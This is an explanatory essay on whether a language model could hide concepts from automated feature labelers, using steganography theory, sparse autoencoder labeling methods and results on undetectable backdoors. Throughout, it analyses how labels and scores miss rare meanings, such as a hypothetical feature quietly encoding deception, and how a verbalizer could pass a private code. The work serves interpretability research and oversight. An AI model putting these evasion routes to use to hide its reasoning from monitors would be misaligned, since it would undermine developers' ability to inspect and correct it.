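# Whether a model can hide its meaning from an automated feature labeler, as steganography hides data

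## How features are labeled automatically, and what steganography is

An automated labeler is a language model that describes, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another model respond to. Researchers use labelers because a large model has too many parts for people to inspect by hand. Steganography is hiding a message inside another message that looks innocent. The question here is whether a model could similarly represent a concept that the labeler's descriptions never mention.

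A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for one concept. Suppose a labeler describes one feature as "formal employment language". The label fits the feature's activity on contracts, job advertisements and letters of resignation, but the feature is also active, more weakly, whenever the model is writing something that will mislead its reader. Anyone who searches the labels for "deception" will miss this feature, and anyone who sees it activate will assume that the model is dealing with paperwork. The label would be the same whether the second meaning arose by accident or because training favored a model whose misleading is hard to spot.

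Features can have double meanings by accident. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature of Meta's Llama 3.1 model with the automatic label "references to coffee" that also fires on the word "coffin". When they suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote words like "casket", so the unlabeled meaning affected the output. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), which tracked labeled features while a model lied in a game, is closer to the invented case. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive in most of the examples, and only one of the expected features, labeled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. The lies were represented under other labels or outside the labeled features. Both results show that labels leave room for a model to hide meaning, though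 neither involves a model doing so on purpose.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. The model under study is called the subject. Activations are hard to interpret number by number because, even where a number is the output of a single neuron, many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the subject represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions.

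A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the current token, which is never negative. An encoder computes the strengths from *x*, and a decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalizes the network for rebuilding *x* inaccurately and for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token. In 2023 Anthropic researchers used this method to rewrite the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer model as 4,096 features. They published the work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability journal. A year later they applied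 the same two-layer design to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million features.

The sum only approximates *x*, and the part it misses has no label. Features can also fail to fire on texts similar to the ones that activate them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability and had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate each feature. Of these features, 82 fired on half of their new texts or fewer. So when a feature doesn't match its label, the cause may be the feature rather than the label.

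### The label-predict-score loop

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) established the method that labelers still follow. The paper applied it to neurons, and others later applied it to sparse autoencoders.

The loop begins when software runs the subject model over a large body of text and records how strongly the feature activates on each token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens. The software then picks excerpts to show the labeler. Excerpts with the highest activations tend to produce specific labels that fit poorly where the feature is only weakly active. Choosing excerpts from the whole range of activations produces labels that cover more but are sometimes too vague to be useful.

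The labeler then reads the excerpts, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description of what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues gave their labeler 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each and put the cost of labeling a million features at $200.

A second model, the scorer, then tests the label through a procedure called simulation. It receives the label and a set of texts without their activations, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

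OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. Just over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or higher, and the vast majority scored poorly. The company also listed reasons a label could fail even with a better labeler. One that is directly relevant to hidden content is that a neuron might represent a concept people have no word for.

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with easier tasks. In detection, the scorer reads a whole excerpt and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scorer sees an excerpt with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighting is right. With the same scorer, detection cost $588 per 100,000 features, against $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation and $18,700 for the form that works without access to the scorer's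 internal probabilities. The easier tasks seem to lose little accuracy, since human ratings of the labels correlated at 0.59 with detection scores and 0.69 with fuzzing scores, compared with 0.60 for simulation.

All of these scores concern when a feature is active, which can differ from what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that pushes the subject toward the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one where the text calls for the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one where the question is who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's automated description does not mention John. To address this problem, Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, which turns a feature up while the subject writes and measures how well the label accounts for the change in the text.

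### A worked example

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the labeler has seen excerpts from contracts and written the label "formal employment language". The scorer then predicts activations for eight new texts on a scale from 0 to 10, with one number per text for simplicity.

| Text | True activation | Predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| "The employee shall give thirty days' written notice." | 9 | 9 |
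| "Remuneration is payable monthly in arrears." | 8 | 8 |
| "The successful candidate will report to the director." | 6 | 7 |
| "The roof has never leaked," from a seller who knows that it has | 3 | 0 |
| "The office party starts at six." | 0 | 1 |
| "Stir in two eggs." | 0 | 0 |
| "The river floods in April." | 0 | 0 |
| "She scored twice before half-time." | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.95, which people in the field would call excellent. Without the seller's lie it would be 0.99, so missing the second meaning lowers it by only 0.04. Under detection, the scorer gets seven of the eight texts right. In a more realistic test, with 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts, three of them lies of this kind, an otherwise perfect label would score 98.5 percent. If the liar were a recruiter inventing a salary, the label would correctly predict a high activation, but for the wrong reason, and its score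 would not drop at all.

A fuller label can score lower than a partial one. In *Automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared automatic labels with labels by human experts. For one feature, the automatic label was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert noticed that the feature also fires on "thus far" and "to date", and the label that included them scored 59 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that qualifications lead the scorer to make mistakes. If they are right, tuning a labeler to raise its score would favor labels that omit the kind of minor second meaning that matters here.

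### Labeling in 2025 and 2026

Paulo and colleagues released software called Delphi with their paper. Parkhamchuk and Payne call it the standard tool for labeling sparse autoencoder features, but when they checked its labels for 50 features by hand, they judged 19 inadequate.

The main change since then is that labelers run experiments. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system in which an agent proposes competing labels for a feature and writes prompts to tell them apart. This should help with double meanings, since an agent can search for texts that contradict its own label. The evidence so far is mixed. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent fixed some of Delphi's mistakes but averaged 81.6 percent across 27 features, against 83.8 for Delphi and 67.6 for the human experts. Those averages are weak evidence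 about which labels are more accurate, given how the scorer treated the label containing "to date".

Some researchers have gone back to studying neurons. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who started OpenAI's 2023 project, disputes that superposition made neurons look muddled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in one modern model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The 2023 project had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. In a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had agents write the descriptions. A judge model could then predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, in a comparison with random text. Random text is an easy contrast, and a rare second meaning would barely lower that figure. Still,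 if most neurons have one main job, as Cammarata believes, a deliberate double meaning would have fewer accidental ones to hide among.

According to Shone and Dunlap, most tools still use learned features or directions, or separate models that describe activations in prose. The natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) are of the last type. One model turns an activation into text, and another rebuilds the activation from that text.

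### The prisoners' problem

The modern theory of steganography starts from a story that the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters on condition that he can read every one, and he will stop the exchange if he sees anything suspicious. The prisoners therefore have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. The hidden plan is called the payload, and the statistical pattern of ordinary letters is called the cover distribution.

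Simmons's warden allows the letters because he hopes to forge one and fool a prisoner with it. The prisoners know this, so they insist on adding to each letter a code that proves who wrote it. Simmons showed that this code can carry a hidden message. In a simplified version, every letter has two valid codes, and a prisoner sends one bit by choosing between them, while the warden sees only a letter with a valid code.

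Encryption would keep the warden from reading the prisoners' letters, but he could see that they were encrypted and stop them for that reason. Steganography hides the fact that there is a message at all. People often combine the two, encrypting a message before hiding it, so that a warden who finds it still can't read it.

Features show the same contrast. The essay *Not all features are created equal* describes a feature that fires on African history, database documentation, Python code and tourist guides to Venice. Its automatic labels score close to chance, so an inspector knows that nobody understands the feature, just as a warden holding an encrypted letter knows that he can't read it. The employment feature, however, has a label with an excellent score, so nobody has a reason to look at it again.

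### Entropy, mutual information and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Information theory uses bits to measure how much someone can hide and how easily someone else can notice. The examples below are illustrative.

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about an outcome before seeing it. It is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over the possible outcomes, weighted by *p*, the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because the observer can usually guess the result. The entropy of a payload, the message being hidden, measures how much information there is to hide. For example, a message that says which of eight equally likely nights an escape will happen on has an entropy of 3 bits.

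Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of another, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin toss and a clue gives the right answer nine times in ten. The clue lowers the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome is under the first than under the second. For a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, compared with a fair one, the divergence is 0.029 bits per toss. After roughly 340 tosses, an observer has, on average, evidence of a thousand to one that the coin is biased. Swapping the two distributions usually changes the divergence,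 and it is infinite if the first can produce an outcome that the second cannot. A warden compares letters that carry a payload with letters that don't, and formal definitions of steganographic security build on the divergence between the two.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), which studies how to detect payloads in language models, applies these measures to a model's internals. It calls a model with a secret reliable if little entropy remains in the secret once the receiver has the output. It calls the model fluent if the part of its activations that produces ordinary text has zero divergence from that of an unmodified model. The paper proves that, under these two conditions, an inspector can't read the secret from that part of the activations alone.

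## Who sends, who receives and who inspects when the message is a feature

The prisoners' problem has a sender, a receiver and a warden who reads everything that passes between them. Automated interpretation has these three roles in two places. Inside the subject model, earlier layers pass activations to later layers, and a labeler inspects the activations. Outside it, one model writes an explanation, a second model uses it, and a person reads it. "Sender" and "receiver" don't imply intent here, since a layer has no aims and training can set up either channel without anyone planning it.

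### From earlier layers to later layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how information moves through one. Each token has a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. The paper calls the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Different layers can use different directions in the stream, so a late layer can read something that an early layer wrote and the layers in between did not use.

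Nothing in the residual stream marks which directions carry a given piece of information. If someone rotated the whole stream, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, the subject model would behave exactly as before. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers and the later layers each contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The neurons' messages therefore have to overlap, which makes even a model that hides nothing hard to read.

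In the example of the employment feature, an early layer detects that the text is going to mislead its reader and slightly raises the feature. Later layers respond to the increase by adjusting the wording. The labeler is the warden, and it misses the feature's second meaning.

The labeler never sees the part of an activation that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, just as a warden never reads a letter he doesn't open. Hiding content there takes no skill. Steganography proper concerns content hidden in the features that the labeler did examine.

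### From an explainer to its scorer

In the labeling loop, the labeler is the sender and the scorer is the receiver. In the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the sender is the verbalizer, the model that writes the text, and the receiver is the reconstructor, the model that rebuilds the activation. In both cases the warden is the person who reads the text and takes it at face value.

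Suppose a verbalizer writes "formal notice of employment" when the subject is being honest and "formal employment notice" when it is misleading someone. A reader would take both phrases to mean the same thing. A reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer could learn to rebuild a different activation from each phrase, which would raise the reconstruction score. The word order carries one bit, just as Simmons's prisoner sends one bit by choosing between two valid codes.

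A private code between the labeler and the scorer requires a shared convention, which joint training can produce. In the ordinary labeling loop, the scorer is usually a general-purpose model not trained with the labeler, so such a code is much less likely to form.

| Role | In the prison | Inside the subject | Between explainer and scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | One prisoner | Earlier layers | Labeler or verbalizer |
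| Receiver | The other prisoner | Later layers | Scorer or reconstructor |
| Warden | Reader of the letters | Labeler | Human reader |
| Innocent message | Ordinary letter | Activation of a model that hides nothing | Text that means what it appears to mean |
| Payload | Escape plan | Concept that no label mentions | Content missing from the plain meaning |

The labeler acts as the warden when it inspects the model's features, and as the sender when it passes labels to a person. A person who relies on these labels therefore needs the labeler both to detect a feature's second meaning and to describe it in words a person would understand.

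### A warden with unlimited computing power

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed the standard measure of how well a scheme hides its messages in 1998. Cachin treated the warden's task as a statistical test. A message comes either from the cover distribution or from the distribution of messages that carry a payload, and the warden has to decide which. A scheme is ε-secure if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is at most ε:

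*D*(cover ‖ payload) ≤ ε

If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical and no amount of inspection helps. If it is small but above zero, the formula limits how often the warden can succeed. The warden's verdict depends only on the message, so the verdicts in the two cases can't diverge more than the messages do. Suppose the warden never raises a false alarm. Every innocent message then gets the verdict "innocent", while a message with a payload gets it with some probability β, the miss rate. The divergence between these verdicts is log₂(1/β), and so:

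log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, which means β ≥ 2^(−ε)

At ε = 0.1 bit, the miss rate is at least 0.933, so the warden catches at most about 7 percent of the messages that carry a payload. The warden can catch more by accepting some false alarms. By the same reasoning, the limit rises to about 10 percent if the warden wrongly flags one in a hundred innocent messages, and to about 25 percent if the warden wrongly flags one in ten.

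Someone inspecting features needs a low false alarm rate. In a dictionary of 34 million features, like the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, a rate of one in a hundred would leave the inspector to hand-check about 340,000 features that have no hidden meaning.

These limits apply when the warden inspects a single message once. Divergence adds up over independent messages, so a sender who keeps using an imperfect scheme gives the warden more and more evidence. Capacity laws describe how much hidden information the sender can pass before the warden has enough evidence to detect it.

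### A warden with limited computing power

Cachin's definition allows the warden unlimited computation, but real wardens have limits that a sender can exploit. Simmons had already pointed out in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that detecting the prisoners' channel could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn turned this idea into a general definition in *Provably Secure Steganography*.

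One definition of security for steganography uses a game. The warden, a computer program, first draws as many innocent messages as it likes. It then gets access to either a sender hiding payloads that the warden chooses or a supply of innocent messages of the same length, and has to guess which it is. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "sender" when there is one and how often it does so when there isn't. For example, a warden that answers "sender" 52 percent of the time when there is a sender and 50 percent when there isn't has an advantage of 0.02. A scheme is secure if no warden within set limits on running time and number of queries has more than a tiny advantage.

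Hopper and his co-authors proved that secure schemes of this kind exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. In one of the paper's schemes, the prisoners share a secret key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible letter in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, the prisoner drafts ordinary letters until the key assigns a 1 to one of them. The warden sees only ordinary letters. A warden who could spot the scheme could also tell the key's assignments from random ones, which the proof assumes is infeasible.

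One of the theorem's conditions fits a model's internals badly. Innocent messages must vary enough that the warden never has an even chance of predicting the next one. But a fixed model produces essentially the same activation every time it reads the same text, so an inspector who has both the model and the text sees no variation that could hide a message. The inspector is uncertain only about which texts will arrive and what activations an honest training run would have produced.

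The sender must also be able to draw independent innocent messages until a suitable one turns up. Hopper and colleagues warn that their proofs assume a perfect source of such messages, and that a real warden could exploit an imperfect one. A layer computes its output once and has no alternatives to choose from, so the theorem doesn't show that a subject could hide content from a labeler.

The definition is still useful because it makes hiding depend on how much the inspector can examine. The labeler in the study by Paulo and colleagues read 40 short excerpts per feature. It could easily miss a second meaning that would be obvious to an inspector who read 40,000.

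### A warden who holds the weights

The prisoners have an advantage over the warden because they share a secret key. A developer inspecting its own model has the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model processes its input. Anything the later layers use to decode a message is either in those weights or in the text given to the model. The developer can see both, so the model has no secret key.

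In *Public-Key Steganography*, von Ahn and Hopper studied prisoners who have never had a chance to agree on a secret. These prisoners cannot hide a message from a warden with unlimited computing power, so they must rely on the warden's computing power being limited. In von Ahn and Hopper's schemes, the receiver has a private key that the warden doesn't know. A subject's later layers, which act as the receiver, have no such secret, because the inspector can run them on any activation and watch the result.

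The inspector has all the information but lacks an explanation of it. Running the later layers produces more activations and eventually some text, but neither identifies the feature with a second meaning or states what that meaning is. Finding them may take more work than anyone can do.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes part of this argument precise for backdoors, which are hidden conditions that make a model behave differently on inputs that meet them. If an attacker installs a backdoor by training the model on examples labeled according to the condition, the training procedure learns the condition from those examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples can therefore run the same procedure and recover the condition. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

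Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the condition rose together when the condition was easy to learn. Both stayed at chance when recovering the condition required solving a problem from cryptography.

Something similar should hold for features. If training gave the employment feature its second meaning through examples marked as misleading or honest, an inspector with as many such examples could probably train a probe to read it. But Kaneko's theorem assumes the defender already has the examples, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't supply them. An inspector who doesn't suspect deception has no reason to collect examples of it. Neither does a labeler, because it is still trying to find out what the feature stands for.

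The theorem also does not cover secrets that enter the model by routes other than the labels. An attacker might tamper with the randomness used in training, set the weights directly, or have the model query an outside service while it runs.

### Hidden content has to affect behavior

A payload that never changed what the subject model does would be harmless. Simmons's prisoners write to each other to plan an escape, and a warden who can't read the plan may still catch them trying to carry it out. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) bases its approach on this point. Hidden content serves some purpose, so its value has to appear in the receiver's actions, and an inspector can look for it there even when the message looks innocent.

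This helps less if the effect is rare. The employment feature's second meaning might influence the output only when the topic is salary negotiation, and an inspector who never tests that topic would miss it.

However, inspectors can create such situations, which gives them a large advantage over a prison warden. Hopper and colleagues also consider active wardens, who alter letters as well as read them. During the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random, in case they carried a hidden message. The theory has to limit what an active warden may change, because one who could replace every letter with a new, ordinary letter would destroy any hidden message.

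Few such limits apply to someone studying a model. The inspector can choose the input, suppress a feature, or swap in an activation from another text, then repeat the test on the same model. A model with fixed weights does not adapt between trials, whereas a prisoner would become more careful if his letters arrived with words missing. Ronge and colleagues ran an intervention of this kind when they suppressed the coffee feature, but the basic labeling loop does not include one.

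An inspector can also paraphrase the explanation before it reaches the scorer. If the reconstructor relied on the order of "employment" and "notice", it would then do worse, even though the explanation means the same to a human reader.

### Nobody knows what an honest model looks like

Both definitions of security compare suspicious messages with innocent ones. A prison warden can learn what innocent letters look like from other prisoners' mail, but nobody has activations from a comparable model that is known to hide nothing.

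Anwar and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Collecting benign examples would require knowing which examples are benign, and that is what the inspector is trying to find out. Examples from another model are a poor substitute, because normal reasoning differs a lot between models and between training methods. Activations from another model are probably an even poorer substitute, since the same direction can stand for different things in two separately trained models.

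*Now You (Still) See Me* avoids the problem by comparing a model that carries a secret with the same model before anyone modified it. A developer could do something similar with copies saved during training, if the hidden content appeared after one of them was saved. Otherwise there is no way to calculate ε, the divergence in Cachin's bound, for a real model. The bound shows what would follow from a given divergence, but nobody can use it to certify that a particular feature carries no hidden content.

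The problem is smaller when the message is an explanation, because people know how an ordinary description reads. Odd wording still doesn't prove there is a private code, since a verbalizer may write oddly for harmless reasons.

Unlike the prisoners, a model can hide a meaning without intending to. Cachin's and Hopper's definitions both compare distributions without reference to purpose, so they apply equally to a second meaning that arose by accident and to one that training favored because it was hard to spot. The label is equally incomplete in both cases, but the cause matters when an inspector improves the labeler. An accidental meaning stays where it is, but hidden content can move if the subject model is still training against the labeler's verdicts.

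### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The strongest results on hiding from an inspector who holds the weights concern backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer who keeps a secret key outside the model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. When the inspector can see the weights, the proof covers only certain simple networks, such as those with one hidden layer.

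The theorem is compatible with the argument from access to the weights, because it involves a person who holds the key and uses it to prepare special inputs. When a subject model's earlier layers pass content to its later ones, there is no outside party to hold a key. The theorem is therefore relevant to hidden features only when someone outside the model is involved.

Researchers have since loosened some of the restrictions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives a guarantee of the same kind for standard image classifiers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a 2024 extension to some language models. This extension is far from practical, and the models without backdoors used for comparison must also contain deliberately scrambled programs. They also note a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions: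 someone without the key can efficiently achieve more than the key allows.

Their own theorem is stronger in one respect, because even an inspector with unlimited computing power and all the weights can barely tell whether the trainer was honest. It covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. In these networks, a dishonest trainer's weights follow almost the same distribution as an honest trainer's.

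This is consistent with the claim that hiding from such an inspector is impossible once there is no secret key, because an unlimited search would still find the secret itself, which is a way of changing any input so that the output barely moves. But honestly trained networks of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly identical outputs, which no efficient algorithm can find, so finding such a pair doesn't show that anyone planted it. With access to the weights, a long enough search can find any hidden content, but it may never reveal whether the content was put there on purpose.

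### Removing what nobody can detect

A defender may be able to neutralize a backdoor without finding it, and the 2022 paper discusses several ways to try. Further training may not be enough, since some of the paper's backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can work if the defender knows roughly how large a change sets off the backdoor, but an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it.

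In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further and proved that it works in some cases. They compared it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

One example is a program that adds numbers, with the sums wrapping around at a fixed limit as hours do on a clock. The program is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs, and nobody knows which. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. An error on the original pair, *x* and *y*, no longer matters, because the program receives that pair only by chance. If errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61 percent of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which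 is almost certain to be correct after enough rounds.

The trick depends on the structure of addition, which lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The 2024 paper proves comparable guarantees for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function dominated by a few simple patterns in the input. The defender doesn't need to see the weights. But the paper also shows that no such method can work without assumptions about the data, and nobody has shown that writing ordinary language has the required kind of structure.

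Interpreters have rougher versions of the same defense. An inspector can replace each activation in the subject model with the sum of its labeled features, which removes anything hidden in the part that the sparse autoencoder failed to rebuild. But the employment feature stays in place, along with its second meaning. An inspector can also reword every explanation before it reaches the scorer, which removes anything that depended on the explainer's exact wording. Both methods discard some legitimate detail, and neither reveals what the hidden content was, as a label should.

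## What a labeler misses when nobody is hiding anything

Labelers often leave out meanings for ordinary reasons. They process a few dozen examples of a feature that may fire millions of times, then write one short phrase. A scorer tests that phrase, but rare meanings barely affect the score. Anyone who claims that a model hid a concept has to show that the labels omit more than these limits would explain.

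### Too few examples

As an illustration, suppose that 0.1 percent of the employment feature's activations occur on text that misleads its reader. If the labeler sees *n* activations picked at random, the chance that at least one comes from misleading text is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a second meaning appears in 1 of every 1,000 examples, a labeler that reads 20 random examples has about a 2 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000 examples. The table gives the chance for more common and less common meanings.

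| Examples shown | Meaning in 10% of activations | Meaning in 1% | Meaning in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2% |
| 40 | 99% | 33% | 4% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

One example of the meaning may not be enough, since a single misleading text among 3,000 looks like noise. A sample needs about 6,300 examples to have a 95 percent chance of including at least three misleading texts.

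These odds determine how strongly an omission suggests that a model is hiding something. Suppose a model hid the second meaning so well that a labeler always missed it. A labeler with 20 examples would miss it 98 percent of the time even if the model hid nothing, so the omission is only 1.02 times as likely if the model is hiding it, which is almost no evidence. If the meaning made up a tenth of the activations, a labeler that reports everything it sees would miss it only 12 percent of the time by chance, and the omission would be about eight times as likely if the model were hiding it.

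Labelers that see mainly the strongest activations are even less likely to notice a meaning that makes the feature fire weakly, as misleading text does in the employment example. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead divided activations into four groups by strength and drew five from each. This doesn't improve the odds of finding a meaning that appears in only 0.1 percent of activations. If all the misleading text falls in the weakest quarter, it makes up 0.4 percent of that quarter, and five examples from that quarter will include some of it about 2 percent of the time, the same as 20 examples drawn at random from all activations.

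DECODE is a tool for checking labels by hand. It separates failures of the sparse autoencoder, such as a feature that fires on unrelated texts, from failures of the labeler. The employment label would count as "missed context", the category for labels that omit a shared topic, domain or tone. The tool also collects labels from three language models and treats agreement among them as a sign of reliability. But the three models can agree on an incomplete label because they all miss the rare meaning. Kim and colleagues recognize that agreement may reflect shared biases, so they add three scores for each label.

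### What a more capable labeler can't fix

A smarter labeler can't name a meaning that its examples don't reveal. Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, makes this limit precise. Suppose a labeler has to pick the correct concept from *M* equally likely candidates. Its chance of error is then at least:

*P*(error) ≥ 1 − (*I*(*C*; *E*) + 1) / log₂ *M*

Here *C* is the correct concept and *E* is the evidence, the excerpts the labeler reads. *I*(*C*; *E*) is their mutual information, the number of bits the excerpts provide about the concept. The denominator, log₂ *M*, is the number of bits needed to single out one of the *M* candidates.

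The 1 in the inequality is the most information, in bits, that the labeler could get from being told whether its guess was right. After that, no uncertainty would remain if the guess was right, and at most log₂ *M* bits would remain if it was wrong. The uncertainty left after reading the excerpts, log₂ *M* − *I*(*C*; *E*), therefore can't exceed 1 + *P*(error) × log₂ *M*. Rearranging this gives the inequality.

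Suppose the employment feature's second meaning is one of 1,024 candidates, so that naming it takes 10 bits. Assume that an excerpt showing the meaning identifies it completely and that other excerpts reveal nothing about it. Twenty random excerpts include one that shows the meaning about 2 percent of the time, so they supply 0.2 bits on average. By the inequality, the chance of error is at least 1 − (0.2 + 1)/10, or 88 percent. The actual chance is about 98 percent. With 3,000 excerpts, the average rises to 9.5 bits, and the inequality no longer implies that the labeler will make any errors.

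The bound applies to any labeler, however capable, as long as it has only these excerpts and no reason to favor one candidate. Someone who already suspects deception has fewer candidates to consider. They can also write misleading sentences and see whether the feature fires, which provides evidence the excerpts lacked.

### One phrase for several meanings

Short labels also lose information, but not because they have too few words. Naming two concepts out of 1,024 takes only 20 bits, and three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry up to 40.

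The labeler has to describe what its excerpts have in common. Even if it sees the seller's lie about the roof, along with 19 contracts, it may ignore the lie and write "formal employment language", which is too narrow. Or it may choose a label that covers all 20 excerpts, such as "formal statements", which is too broad. Neither label would turn up in a search for "deception".

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) addresses this by sorting a feature's examples into clusters and giving the feature several descriptions. That helps when the second meaning is common enough to form a cluster. But the number of clusters is fixed, so a single odd example will probably be grouped with examples of another meaning. Clustering also can't recover a meaning that is absent from the examples.

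### Scores that barely notice

A good score should fall when a label is too broad or too narrow, but many scores respond to only one of these faults. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows this with a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One possible score is the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the label. "Animal" does as well as "pet" on this score, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Another is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. "Dog" gets a perfect score here because both dogs activate the neuron.

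Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for labels on units of image and language models. They imitated a label that is too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs a correct label covered, and one that is too broad by adding as many inputs as the correct label already covered. Only five scores reliably fell in both cases, including the ordinary correlation between predicted and true activations.

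The choice of inputs matters as much as the formula. When the label became too broad, correlation fell for 99.9 percent of units on random inputs, but for only 60 percent when half of the inputs were the ones that activated the unit most strongly. Including such inputs is a practice that goes back to the original 2023 labeling method.

Half of a meaning is much easier to notice than a thousandth. Suppose a label perfectly predicts the feature's main meaning and ignores a second one. If the ignored part is uncorrelated with the prediction and accounts for a share *s* of the variance in the true activations, the correlation between prediction and truth is:

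√(1 − *s*)

When a thousandth of the label is missing (*s* = 0.001), the correlation is 0.9995. Oikarinen and colleagues required a score to drop by 0.001 to pass their test. Correlation drops by only 0.0005 here, so it would fail, although it passes when half of the label is missing.

A meaning that occurs in 0.1 percent of a feature's activations usually accounts for even less of the variance if it activates the feature weakly, because variance depends on the square of the strength. If the feature activates at strength 9 for contracts and 3 for lies, the lies account for about 0.01 percent of the variance, and predictions that leave them out still have a correlation of 0.9999 with the real activations. Most real labels score well below 1. Omitting a thousandth of the variance lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.7994, while chance alone typically shifts such a score by about 0.01 on a test of 1,000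 texts.

### Features that fail to fire

Some losses occur before the labeler sees anything. Tian and colleagues found features that don't fire on new texts resembling the ones that activate them. A bad label couldn't have caused this, because the test used no labels. A language model wrote ten new texts for each feature, using only 15 short excerpts, ten of them the strongest available. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

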